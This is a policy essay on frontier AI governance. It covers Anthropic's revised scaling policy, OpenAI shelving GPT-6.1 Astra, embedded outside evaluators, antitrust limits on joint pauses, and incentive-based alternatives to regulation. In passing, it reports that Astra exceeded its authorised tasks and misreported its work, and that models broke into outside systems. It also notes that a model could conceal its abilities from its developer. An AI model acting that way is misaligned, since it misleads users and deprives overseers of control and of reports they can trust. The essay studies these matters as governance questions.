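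That last reason directly links a lack of regulatory will to a weaker safety promise. However, a company has an interest in blaming politics for a decision that also suits its business. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition". The two explanations are hard to separate, because a rule that applied to every company would have reduced the competitive disadvantage of keeping the promise.

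In its new policy, Anthropic promises delays only under certain conditions involving "highly capable" models. It currently defines these as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
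| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close race against at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay |

The promise to match careful competitors resembles the pledges in Han and colleagues' race model, which took effect only if both developers made them. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its evidence about competitors is strong enough. The pessimist worries most about the last row.

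The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, since the second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would require expensive safeguards. They prefer an honest, weaker policy to a promise the company would not keep, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

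thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier case, in which the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without fully defining the next safety level, although it had promised in 2023 to define that level first. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original approach.

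The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct when complying was not too burdensome. To comply, the company developed filters, which it still uses, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic now also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It must have an outsider review a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

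OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for voluntary restraint. The company planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what work it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model was less likely than before to give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI held back a product that was better in a way customers would have noticed.

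However, customers would also have noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The delay was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company was also under unusual scrutiny. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI had stopped training its top models on tasks with external tools only a week earlier, after a summer of incidents.

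Anthropic withdrew an open-ended promise that could have made it lose its place at the frontier, while OpenAI accepted a delay of weeks to fix a faulty product. Both decisions are what we would expect if competition allows moderate precautions but not very burdensome ones. The second premise is therefore too strong for ordinary product safety, though it is more plausible for a danger that would take a year to fix and that users would never see.

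### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to quietly break a voluntary promise. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms.

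| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Anthropic cannot veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
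| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

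METR's access at Anthropic is by far the broadest, though it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since explaining a danger sometimes requires details that a rival could copy.

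OpenAI's restrictions on evaluators would make it hard to find problems nobody expected. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, saying that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least report the refusal. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

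Time is another limit. Two METR employees and a third researcher investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, and they had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

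Developers choose these evaluators, so the doubts about auditors under the Accord apply to them too. The arrangements still improve on the 2023 promises, which left outsiders to judge companies by what the companies chose to publish. They do less to help rivals trust each other enough to slow down together, which Fudenberg and Koh hoped evaluators might do. Anthropic, for example, would learn little about how fast OpenAI is moving from a report on misbehaviour in one of OpenAI's training runs.

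### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Developers could also cooperate directly, but they risk breaking antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several forms of cooperation, from joint testing and sharing accident reports to an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. The legal risk depends heavily on the form. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement that year, so antitrust law has evidently not prevented the milder forms.

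A joint pause is legally riskier because competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they sell. American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a justification for such agreements. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, even though the association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. This supports the labs' view, which Sacks disputes, that they need an exemption, at least for a joint slowdown.

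Felstead worries that uncertainty may deter companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. Until 2024, American antitrust agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Anthropic asked that year for guidance specific to AI safety. Congress could protect some kinds of cooperation by law, or the agencies could explain in advance what they would tolerate. Either would need less political will than a mandate, since it would impose no costs on developers. The protection would have to be narrow, because companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or exclude new competitors.

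### Whether incidents lead to rules in time

The third premise concerns timing as well as will, and governments that have delayed for years have sometimes acted quickly after a disaster. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been before Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. By June 1938, Congress had required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

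The AI incidents of 2026 have so far had weaker effects, and Congress has passed nothing comparable to the drug law of 1938. After models from three companies broke into outside systems, the leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord. Mascellino reports that Trump told journalists AI firms should police themselves. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

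The breaches had no death toll comparable to the elixir's, which may explain part of the difference. The companies themselves also disclosed many of the breaches to the public. If disclosure leads to lawsuits, developers have a reason to look less carefully for incidents, unless the law punishes them more for hiding an incident than for reporting it.

Self-regulation after an accident can work better than the Accord's critics expect. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Arbel credits with spreading professional safety norms before regulators codified them. But those operators already needed a licence from a federal commission that could shut down their reactors, and AI developers have no equivalent regulator.

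Rules that follow an incident also tend to address that incident. The Accord's clause on hacking and the June order's test of cyber capabilities might not help with a model that conceals its abilities from its developer. Such a danger might also cause a large accident without causing a small one first. An article in Lawfare supporting California's SB 1047 warned that a wait-and-see approach could delay restrictions "until it is far too late".

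Even the eight months Congress took to act after the elixir deaths could be too long for AI. OpenAI once considered a model unsafe to release and replaced it with a newer one in less than two months. The possibility that an incident will prompt regulation is therefore a fair objection to the claim that governments will never act, but a weaker one to the claim that they will not act in time. Europe is a partial exception because its duties on frontier models already apply, though they do not limit the pace of development.

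### The argument that less regulation was safer

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk think the absence of strict rules was no loss. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case through four short stories about strict AI laws:

- A safety engineer worries about a new model's unexplored abilities, but her manager makes her spend her time on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because an outdated rule requires it.
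- An agency refuses computing power for harmless research into how models work, while it approves large requests from defence contractors with long-standing government relationships.
- The United States shuts down its AI labs, and research moves to countries that care less about safety.
- A licence requirement for large models eliminates the ones that anyone can download, and a few large companies gain a monopoly.

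The post presents these as patterns rather than forecasts and says some of them exclude each other. Anthropic's experience with its own policy is evidence for the first pattern. The 2023 policy called for a comprehensive assessment every three months. The company found that this forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of other work, and it extended the interval to six months in 2024. It also decided that models with the level of self-copying ability it had first considered did not need the stricter safeguards it had planned. If a legislature had written the 2023 policy into law, Anthropic would have had to follow both rules until the legislature changed them.

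*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* adds that companies would present a new and more dangerous model as a small improvement on an old one to avoid another certification. It compares this with Boeing, which treated its 737 MAX as a variant of an existing aircraft. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

A later post, *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, focuses more on governments' incentives. It argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, and that none was seriously considering rules against misaligned AI. If so, governments given more power over AI would not use it against the main danger. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives this argument some support, since officials used export law against one company they were already in conflict with.

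One commenter on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* replied that supporters of regulation know it often misfires but expect a world without it to be worse. Another, Richard Ngo, thought that supporters had written too little about how regulatory capture could increase extinction risk. Aviation is the usual counterexample to the sceptics. Few people would prefer to fly without its rules, even though they are slow, favour large manufacturers, and can be circumvented, as the 737 MAX shows. The comparison is imperfect because AI researchers still disagree about what would make a powerful model safe, while engineers largely agree on what makes an aircraft safe.

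The sceptics' warnings are mostly about strict regulation, which no Western government adopted before 2024. The record since then cannot show whether strict rules would have backfired, and it does not show that weak ones made models safer. But if Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause is even partly true, weak regulation did clear harm in that case.

A law that prescribes a particular test can become useless within a year as the technology changes, while a duty to report incidents or a power to inspect a company can remain useful. But broader powers bring back the risk of favouritism, so they would need published criteria and a right of appeal.

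### Options that need less political will

Governments that will not restrain developers can still change their incentives. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* says that law is only one of several constraints on companies, and that norms and markets can be just as effective. That is optimistic when the main problem is a race between developers, but some of the alternatives to law are easy enough to try.

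A tax credit for safety research would address the first premise by making that research cheaper for companies. Arbel models the credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on rare diseases and was followed by hundreds of new drugs. With a 25 percent credit, a $100 million safety project would cost a lab $75 million, so the lab would take on some projects that were not quite worth the full price. The government would also subsidise research the lab was going to do anyway.

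The harder problem is deciding what counts as safety research, since much of it also makes models more capable. Arbel proposes audits and thinks labs have little reason to divert the money, because they already spend so much on capabilities. But a lab could claim the credit without diverting any money, by relabeling existing work. Even with a well-designed credit, the second premise would still hold, because more safety research does not stop developers from racing, and in Gan's model it made them race faster.

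Procurement also addresses the first premise by creating customers who pay for kinds of safety that other buyers ignore. Arbel suggests that developers with a good safety record should get priority for government contracts and faster security clearances. Another proposal is a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent for businesses that use certified models, which would also reward foreign developers that met the standard. Both proposals depend on a certificate that measures actual safety. Arbel cites a voluntary workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below average, but safer workplaces were probably more likely to join.

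A state can act when Congress does not, which addresses the third premise. State law can also weaken the second premise if it holds every developer that does business in the state to the same standard. California's SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, although the law had been in force for almost two months. It leaves most of a safety framework's content to the developer. A state could set minimum content for these frameworks or require a delay before release, but Congress might then override the state's law.

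The first premise is weakest where a developer might cause more harm than it could pay for, and insurance could help narrow that gap. From 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, since it lost money when they exploded. An AI insurer could likewise demand tests and charge careless developers more. But it would have trouble setting a price with so few past losses to base it on, and no private insurer could cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

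American nuclear law requires reactor operators to carry private insurance and, after a large accident, to share the cost of claims that exceed their coverage, up to a limit. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' precautions. But developers would probably not create such a pool voluntarily, so it would require more political will than other forms of insurance.

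Technical standards mainly help with the second premise. Developers cannot easily match each other's safeguards or hold each other to promises when each company measures danger differently. Competitors also run less antitrust risk when they write a testing standard together than when they agree on release dates. The difficulty is scientific. Anthropic found that it could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, and a standards body cannot fix that by choosing one of the tests.

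Standards for access are easier to write. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose any limits on access and any redactions. If a standards body adopted those terms, government buyers and insurers could require them without a new federal law, and states could write them into their audit rules. OpenAI could then no longer defend narrower terms by saying that no standard exists.
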